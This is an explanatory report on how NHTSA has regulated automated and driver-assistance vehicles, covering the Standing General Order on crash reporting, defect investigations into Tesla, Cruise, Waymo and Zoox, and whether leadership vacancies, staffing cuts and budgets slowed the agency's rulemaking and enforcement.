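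Peter Simshauser signed the next amendment as chief counsel on 24 April 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Companies must report minor crashes involving an automated driving system only if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the vehicle crashed alone, or it struck something. When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one has to report, and companies don't have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. Noncompliance can still bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

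The amendment also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes if the only trigger was a towed vehicle. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* singled out this change and argued that the department should have strengthened the program instead. NHTSA has lost some information, but it still receives reports of the crashes most likely to reveal a deadly defect.

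Jonathan Morrison answered "Yes" when Senator Gary Peters asked whether he would support keeping the order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. He has kept that promise so far. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA rejected a request to drop driver assistance from the order, saying that reports on those systems had informed "numerous NHTSA investigations", and declined to add near misses. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to write it into a regulation, which would be harder to revoke.

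The White House budget office approved the crash data collection for three years in March 2023. By May 2026 NHTSA was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. By law, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. However, NHTSA published crash reports running to mid-May 2026, so at least some companies kept filing.

The data are useful for identifying crashes worth investigating but are a poor basis for ranking companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that manufacturers whose cars automatically transmit data submit more reports, while others may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Companies also do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so the totals are not crash rates.

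### The second Autopilot case

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 765,000 Teslas after 11 crashes in which cars using Autopilot or Tesla's cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 830,000 cars in June 2022, the month Cliff took office as confirmed administrator. Tesla filed a recall of just over two million vehicles on 12 December 2023, two weeks before Carlson stopped serving as acting administrator. A software update added more warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive.

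NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, under Sophie Shulman, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of Autopilot seemed to play a part. At the same time, it opened a recall query into whether the update worked, because Teslas had continued to crash after receiving it. Cliff, Carlson and Shulman each ran the agency for part of the case, which became more serious under each of them. The case took 28 months to produce a recall. Slow investigations were a wider problem. DOT OIG, the department's inspector general, found in 2023 that the defects office missed its own deadlines.

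### Cruise

Under Carlson, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022, after its cars braked too hard or stopped and blocked traffic. The agency opened another in October 2023 over how the cars behaved around pedestrians. Earlier that month in San Francisco, a human driver had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November to change how they responded after a crash.

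The company had left the dragging out of its first reports under the Standing General Order. On 30 September 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer federal monitoring. Under the 2016 regulation, the chief counsel could not settle a penalty that large, but Shulman could approve it as deputy administrator. The braking investigation had ended that August with a recall of almost 1,200 vehicles. The change from Carlson to Shulman did not weaken either case, although the penalty was small for a company of General Motors' size.

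### Cases that passed from Biden to Trump

Under Shulman, NHTSA opened an investigation of 444 Waymo vehicles in May 2024, after 22 reports of collisions with objects such as gates and parked cars, or of possible traffic violations. The agency closed it in July 2025, when Simshauser was probably in charge, after Waymo had issued two recalls to improve how its software handled poles, gates and chains.

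In October 2024 NHTSA began examining how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system despite its name, performs in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility. The case covered 2.4 million cars. The new administration kept the case open, and in May 2025 investigators used it to question Tesla about the robotaxi service it was about to start in Austin. In August 2025 NHTSA also opened a case over Tesla's late crash reports.

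In March 2023 NHTSA began investigating how Zoox could certify that a vehicle without manual controls met the safety standards. It closed the case in August 2025 and announced a demonstration exemption for Zoox at the same time. Foley & Lardner's *Driving Into 2026* calls this a significant shift, since earlier applicants had waited so long for exemptions that they withdrew. The exemption allowed Zoox to operate, but NHTSA made no public finding that the company's original certification had been wrong.

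NHTSA opened two more large cases in October 2025, during Morrison's first weeks. One covered about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The other covered about 2,000 Waymos after a news report that one had driven around a stopped school bus. Sidley notes that NHTSA opened one case that year based only on a media report, without a crash or complaint, a description that fits the Waymo inquiry.

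| Case | Opened | Vehicles at opening, unless noted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, first case | June 2016, Rosekind | About 43,800 at closing | Closed in January 2017 under Rosekind; no defect found |
| Tesla Autopilot, second case | August 2021, Cliff | 765,000 | Recall of two million in December 2023 under Carlson; recall query in April 2024 under Shulman |
| Cruise braking | December 2022, Carlson | 242 | Recall in August 2024 under Shulman |
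| Cruise and pedestrians | October 2023, Carlson | 594 | Recall in November 2023 under Carlson; related reporting penalty in September 2024 under Shulman |
| Waymo collisions | May 2024, Shulman | 444 | Closed in July 2025, probably under Simshauser, after two recalls |
| Tesla in poor visibility | October 2024, Shulman | 2.4 million | Continued after the change of President |
| Waymo and school buses | October 2025, Morrison | About 2,000 | Recall in December 2025; recall query in November 2026 |
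| Cybercab certification | September 2026, Morrison | About 1,000 | Audit of Tesla's technical case |

### Enforcement in 2026

Morrison told the 2026 National AV Safety Forum that NHTSA would not be "shy about using our enforcement power". On 8 July he wrote to driverless vehicle developers about what he called a clear pattern of interference with first responders. According to NHTSA (2026), vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and refused to treat emergency scenes as rare exceptions.

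The letter called for solutions and promised both meetings by the end of the month and enforcement against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns. It did not order a recall or set a deadline for fixing the vehicles.

NHTSA was quicker with Tesla's Cybercab, opening its audit on 3 September, the day Tesla began commercial rides in Austin. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reported that dozens of the cars were on the streets, though the audit covers an estimated 1,000. The car has no manual controls or mirrors, but Tesla had certified that it met every applicable standard. NHTSA wants to know how far that certification depended on Tesla's own judgment that some standards did not apply. The agency was still proposing to remove the requirement for a brake pedal, so Tesla's answer on that standard could be especially important.

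The Waymo school-bus case has raised doubts about the company's software fix. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025 and reported that it had updated all affected vehicles by 17 November. But NHTSA says most of the incidents that investigators identified happened after that date. The agency opened a recall query on 6 November 2026.

According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations during the 2025 school year. In one incident, a Waymo stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. That suggests better detection of school buses may not be enough if remote staff also make mistakes.

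These cases show an active enforcement program for driverless vehicles. NHTSA's oversight of driver assistance is more contested. In a letter to Morrison about the two fatal crashes it had investigated, the NTSB cited "insufficient federal oversight" of partial automation (NTSB, 2026).

### How many investigations NHTSA opens

Safety Research & Strategies (2019), a safety consultancy, counted 186 investigations opened in 1988, 123 in 2008, 34 in 2018 and one in the first three months of 2019. The 2019 count overstates the decline. A government shutdown took up most of January, and NHTSA reported opening 37 investigations over the whole year.

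| Period | Investigations opened | Vehicle recalls influenced by NHTSA | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 123 | 271 | Before Rosekind |
| 2015 | 65 | 75 | Rosekind |
| 2016 | 28 | 58 | Rosekind |
| 2017 | 33 | 48 | Mainly Danielson, then King |
| 2018 | 34 | 57 | King |
| 2019 | 37 | 47 | King, then Owens |
| Mid-March to November 2024 | 21 | – | Shulman |
| Mid-March to November 2025 | 28 | – | Probably Simshauser, then Morrison |
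| January to 19 November 2026 | About 38 | – | Morrison |

The sharpest recent drop came in 2016, when Rosekind was the confirmed administrator. Penalties also fell that year. By Safety Research & Strategies' count, NHTSA imposed more than $404 million in 2015, but in 2016 it fined only four entities, and the largest fine was $1 million. The total was $130,000 in 2017 and $20,000 in 2018. The consultancy thought enforcement followed the party in power, which may help explain the low penalties in 2017 and 2018 but not the 2016 drop under Obama.

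NHTSA said investigations fell because regular meetings with manufacturers led them to recall vehicles earlier and without a formal case. The consultancy also suspected that informal screening had replaced some investigations, but complained that the screening left no public record. NHTSA's explanation is plausible because recalls rose over the longer period, but the totals aren't enough to determine how many of those recalls the meetings caused.

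The counts also depend on what they include. Safety Research & Strategies counted petitions and queries as well as preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses, so the same suspected defect could appear twice if NHTSA upgraded the case. Damavandi and Astvansh collected 628 investigations opened between January 2009 and May 2021, or about 51 a year, for *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*. Safety Research & Strategies' figures for 2009 to 2018, plus NHTSA's 37 for 2019, add up to 622. That would leave only six for the next 17 months, so the sources almost certainly counted differently.

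Sidley found only one new investigation in the first two months of the second Trump administration and 28 from mid-March through November 2025. Foley & Lardner counted about 33 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Judging by its case numbers, NHTSA opened about 38 in 2026 by 19 November, assuming it numbers each type of case consecutively.

But 14 of those 38 were petitions, which NHTSA has to consider. Only nine were preliminary evaluations, compared with 17 in Sidley's shorter period in 2025. The higher total for 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Morrison's NHTSA was looking for more defects on its own initiative. The totals also count every case equally, whether it is an inquiry into broken clips on a child seat, opened after five reports, or one into millions of Teslas.

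### Recalls that NHTSA influenced

An influenced recall is one that a manufacturer carries out at NHTSA's urging during or after an investigation. A table from NHTSA shows that influenced vehicle recalls, for defects and for failures to meet safety standards, fell from 75 in 2015 to 47 in 2019, the last year it covers. With tires, child seats and other equipment included, the total fell from 97 to 57.

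The number of recalls is a poor measure of how many vehicles they reached. In 2019, the 47 influenced recalls were about 5% of all vehicle recalls but covered 17.6 million of the 38.6 million vehicles recalled. The series also omits recalls that followed an informal conversation, an approach NHTSA said it was using more.

A count limited to vehicle recalls would also leave out Waymo's school-bus recall, 25E084, which changed how thousands of robotaxis drive. The "E" in its number marks it as an equipment recall.

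## Whether the vacancies slowed NHTSA's work

Between 2017 and 2025, NHTSA missed deadlines that Congress had set for safety rules, and its defect investigations ran far past their targets. Safety groups blamed the delays partly on the lack of a Senate-confirmed administrator. Their argument is reasonable, but much of the delay began before 2017, and unconfirmed leaders produced very different results under different presidents.

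### The argument that vacancies weaken the agency

Safety groups made the argument most clearly in August 2022, when Steven Cliff announced he was leaving after less than three months as administrator. In *Biden's NHTSA Chief Departure Reignites Traffic Safety Worries* (Byington, 2022), Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association said that a confirmed official can lobby Congress more effectively, while an acting head or a deputy may be more careful about what they say. Jane Terry of the National Safety Council, an advocacy group, said it was hard to put safety measures in place without confirmed leadership.

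Short tenures may also matter, because a leader who expects to leave within a year has little reason to start a rule that could take five. The White House or a manufacturer may prefer to wait for the next leader. Acting leadership can also bring legal risk, as when Republican senators argued that Ann Carlson's actions were void.

In September 2017, the U.S. Tire Manufacturers Association urged the White House to nominate an administrator, according to The Truth About Cars' *The NHTSA* (2017). The same article mentioned a suspicion that the administration was deliberately leaving posts empty to keep agencies small and avoid rules that industry might dislike. If so, the vacancy was partly a result of the President's priorities and not a separate cause of delay.

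The groups' main evidence was the number of road deaths. In a July 2021 letter, the National Safety Council (2021) and other advocates put the 2020 toll at 38,680. GHSA (2022) and four other groups cited an estimate of 42,915 for 2021, a 16-year high, in a letter sent on the day of Cliff's announcement. These figures explain the groups' concern but are little evidence of the vacancy's effect. In March 2020, when NHTSA had gone three years without an administrator, a department official, Sullivan (2020), wrote to Congress that deaths were declining.

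Lawmakers focused more on missed deadlines. In September 2020 three House Democrats, led by Frank Pallone, asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, to find out why NHTSA had failed to complete nearly 20 required rules, reports and research projects on time. Claims Journal (2020) noted that the agency had never gone so long without a permanent head. In their letter, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2020), the lawmakers asked about expertise, personnel and how NHTSA set its priorities. Democratic senators made much the same complaint about late rules in November 2022, when their own party held the White House, according to Claims Journal's *Democratic Senators Press US Auto Agency on Safety Rules* (2022).

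### The rules that Congress ordered

GAO answered the House Democrats in April 2022. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) reports that NHTSA had finished six of the 22 rules that Congress had ordered in two transportation laws, from 2012 and 2015. The 22 rules covered matters such as child seats, tires and recall notices. None dealt with automated driving, but they are still a useful test of how well the agency could complete a rule.

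GAO examined five of the rules closely to find out what caused the delays, and interviewed the NHTSA staff responsible and six regulatory experts. Staff cited administration or agency priorities for four of the five rules, the complexity of the subject for three, and a lack of resources for two. They cited slow reviews and a large number of public comments once each.

More than one of these causes slowed a rule on electronic recall notices that NHTSA proposed in September 2016. Priorities changed, and the agency's lawyers were busy with the recall of tens of millions of Takata airbag inflators. A side-impact test for child seats took more than ten years because researchers had to develop a new crash test and a new dummy.

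GAO's report does not mention the vacancy or acting leaders, which is modest evidence against the claim that the vacancies slowed NHTSA's work. GAO warned that its small sample could not represent NHTSA's other rules, and staff may have been reluctant to blame their own leadership. "Agency priorities" could also include the effects of lacking a leader with enough influence to push a rule through.

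According to GAO's appendix, 19 of the 22 rules had deadlines, and 13 of those deadlines passed before Mark Rosekind left in January 2017. NHTSA missed all 13. It had finished three of those rules late when he left, so his successors inherited ten overdue rules. By April 2022, 14 rules were overdue, including eight of those ten. The earlier vacancy, in 2014, may explain some of the 13 missed deadlines, but ten of them passed while a confirmed administrator was in office.

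NHTSA finished four of the 22 rules in the four and a half years before Rosekind left in 2017, and two in the next five years. That fits the argument that vacancies slowed its work, although the early rules may have been easier. One of them required seat belts on motor coaches. NHTSA had begun work on it in 2009 and had done most of the research before Congress ordered it.

President Trump's policy on regulation is a stronger explanation for the slowdown. His January 2017 executive order required agencies to identify two existing rules to repeal for every new one they proposed. NHTSA still began 47 rulemakings without an administrator between fall 2017 and fall 2020, but GAO found that 42 of them were deregulatory.

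NHTSA became more productive under President Biden, though it still had almost no confirmed leadership. In its *Rulemaking Status Report*, the agency counted 37 final rules and 25 proposed rules over the three years to December 2024, and attributed this output partly to extra money from the 2021 infrastructure law. One of the final rules requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA proposed it in June 2023 under Carlson and finished it eleven months later under Sophie Shulman. In contrast, Senator Maria Cantwell told Jonathan Morrison that NHTSA had issued no new safety standards while he was chief counsel in the first Trump administration, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

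The total of 37 probably includes some minor rules. NHTSA still had a backlog in December 2024, when it had completed 38 of the 57 rulemakings that Congress ordered in 2012, 2015 and 2021. This count cannot be compared directly with GAO's, because NHTSA lists 46 rulemakings from the 2012 and 2015 laws and GAO lists 22.

NHTSA gave a reason for each delay, usually unfinished research or competition from other required rules. Sometimes the law was a problem. For example, Congress wanted tire-pressure monitors that drivers could reset after changing or rotating their tires, but not in a way that hid an underinflated tire. A confirmed administrator would have faced the same difficulty.

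Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reported in August that the December 2024 figures were still the latest public count, so it is unclear whether the backlog has shrunk under Morrison.

GAO also found a management problem that had little to do with who was in charge. NHTSA set schedules for reviewing draft rules but did not consistently do so for the research and writing that came first. The agency's rulemaking procedures dated from 2002 and left this to individual offices. GAO made four recommendations, all of which NHTSA accepted. According to GAO, by early 2026 the agency had fully carried out only one, to put its reports to Congress online, and had partly addressed another, to give Congress more information about unfinished rules. The two on scheduling remained open, and GAO asked for an update in February, five months after Morrison's confirmation.

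### Slow defect investigations

In May 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*. The auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021 and found that 33 had missed their time targets. In the 2018–2019 sample, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days against a target of 365.

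The averages for 2021 were much lower, at 296 days for preliminary evaluations and 307 for the one engineering analysis. But half of the 2021 cases were still open when the auditors did their analysis, so the drop isn't good evidence that the office had become faster.

Staff blamed limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and long exchanges with manufacturers. They also said managers needed time to word petition rejections tactfully. In one case, managers granted a manufacturer more time in April 2021 but did not tell the investigator, who therefore did not draft the paperwork until October. These problems arose well below the administrator's level, though a stronger administrator might have pushed the office to fix them.

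Shulman, replying as deputy administrator, said missed targets did not show that NHTSA's work was inadequate. She wrote that the agency did not wait for a case to close before holding a manufacturer to account, and sometimes kept one open to check that a recall had worked. This is a fair defense of some long cases, but it does not explain why NHTSA took 331 days to answer one petition and 695 to answer another, when its regulations allow 120.

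The audit cannot show what difference a confirmed administrator would have made, because NHTSA had none in any of the years sampled. The office's problems predated the vacancies. The inspector general had been auditing it for 20 years, and published another critical report in 2015, when Rosekind was the confirmed administrator. That report followed NHTSA's failure to spot faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars, though most of the mistakes it described happened before he arrived.

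The number of new cases also changed little. The office opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, compared with 17 and four a year from 2018 to 2021. Meanwhile, its staff grew from 54 to 88 between 2016 and 2021. Neither the vacancy nor the extra staff seems to have had much effect on how many cases the office opened, although these counts do not measure how difficult the cases were.

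In 2023 the average age of NHTSA's open investigations was the highest in its history, according to The Wall Street Journal's *NHTSA Failed to Complete Defect Probes in Timely Manner, Government Audit Finds* (2023). One of the longest, into airbag inflators made by ARC Automotive, had lasted eight years, so it began around 2015, when NHTSA had a confirmed administrator. In 2023, when it had no confirmed administrator, the agency demanded a recall of 67 million inflators, and ARC refused. The length of the case supports the complaint that NHTSA was slow, but such a large recall demand seems inconsistent with the idea that temporary leaders avoid big fights.

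### Staff and money

When GAO published its report in early 2022, NHTSA had about 600 employees. It grew quickly over the next two years and then lost nearly a third of its staff.

| Date | Employees | In charge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 722 | Carlson | Eno Center for Transportation |
| October 2024 | 791 | Shulman | Eno Center for Transportation |
| 20 January 2025 | 792 | Change of President | Eno Center for Transportation |
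| Mid-2025 | 591 | Probably Peter Simshauser | Eno Center for Transportation |
| January 2026 | 554 | Morrison | Congressional Research Service |

The first four figures are official headcounts that the Eno Center for Transportation (2025) took from material released around the time of the President's budget request. The last is from the Congressional Research Service, which links to the federal personnel office's workforce data and gives the 2024 peak as 790. Laing (2025) reports in *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff* that budget documents show 675 employees in fiscal 2023 and 805 in fiscal 2024. These numbers differ somewhat from the headcounts but show the same growth.

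From its staffing peak to January 2026, NHTSA lost 30% of its employees. Over roughly the same period, the workforce at 22 large federal agencies fell by just over 11%, according to GAO (2026). Most of those who left NHTSA took an offer to resign or retire early. Of the 226 people who had left by 23 October 2025, 191 did so this way, according to internal figures in the Eno Center for Transportation's *DOT Staffing, Outside FAA, Down 21 Percent Since Inauguration*.

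The cuts also cost three of the seven members of the team that oversees automated vehicles their jobs in February 2025, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025), which summarized a Washington Post report. One fired engineer said that very few federal employees had understood the technology well even before the cuts, and that their number was now "almost nonexistent". Fortune (2025) attributed the job cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk. NHTSA was investigating Musk's company Tesla, and said it would enforce the law on all manufacturers.

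Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). His statement is hard to reconcile with the firings on the automation team, unless he did not count those jobs as safety-critical.

Funding followed a similar pattern. Rulemaking accounted for only $23.8 million of NHTSA's $1.1 billion budget in fiscal 2021, about 4% less than in 2012 after inflation. The infrastructure law then authorized increasing the agency's overall budget by more than 50%. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $1.6 billion, 6.8% less than the previous year, and Congress provided $23 million less than requested.

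The timing of these staffing changes does not match the vacancies. NHTSA's staff grew under leaders without Senate confirmation, and most of the 2025 losses came before Morrison arrived. He has run the agency with far fewer people than Shulman had.

### Comparing the leaders

NHTSA's temporary leaders had different records, which suggests that the vacancy was not the main cause of the agency's problems. Under Heidi King and James Owens, the agency relied on voluntary guidance for automated vehicles and worked mainly on removing rules. Under Cliff, Carlson and Shulman, it ordered companies to report crashes, pressed Tesla into recalling two million cars and issued the emergency braking standard. All five led the agency without Senate confirmation, except during Cliff's three months as confirmed administrator. The difference probably came from the presidents they served and, under Biden, the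 additional money.

NHTSA imposed 49 civil penalties in President Obama's eight years and seven in President Trump's first four, according to the news organization FairWarning. The seven included a $210 million penalty against Hyundai and Kia, which NHTSA called a record, although the actual fine was $81 million. The agency could evidently still penalize a large manufacturer without a confirmed administrator.

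Comparing leaders from the same party is a better test of whether confirmation matters. Among the Democrats, Rosekind was confirmed, but his 2016 policy on automated vehicles was voluntary and lasted only a year. The crash-reporting order issued under Cliff, then a deputy, was binding and is still in force. This shows that a deputy could take an important and lasting step, but not that Cliff was the more effective leader, because Rosekind had less time and the technology was less mature. Comparing Cliff's record before and after his confirmation would be a closer test, but his 95 days as confirmed administrator are too few to judge.

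The Republican comparison is slightly more favorable to the vacancy argument. Under Morrison, NHTSA has proposed changes to several old standards in about a year, with a much smaller staff than it had under Shulman. Under Owens, it had also proposed adapting its old crash-protection standards. On driving competence, it only asked for comments under Owens, while Morrison wants binding rules, though these are still at an early stage. However, Duffy announced the framework behind these proposals in April 2025, five months before Morrison's confirmation, and companies now have driverless vehicles on the road that need the changes. Most of the new rules were still proposals in fall 2026, and finishing them will be a harder test of Morrison's influence and the effect of the staff cuts.

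The claim that a confirmed administrator has more influence in Congress is hard to check. By August 2022, a bill for a national framework for automated vehicles had been stalled for years, and Byington reported that lawmakers and the Biden administration were each urging the other to act. A strong administrator might have helped break that deadlock, but Rosekind did not get the new powers he wanted either.

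There are also very few cases to compare, because only Rosekind and Morrison have served as confirmed administrator for more than a few months since 2015. They served under different parties and more than eight years apart. The vacancies may well have made NHTSA somewhat slower or more cautious, but with so few confirmed administrators, an effect of that size would be almost impossible to separate from the effects of changes in presidents, budgets and technology.
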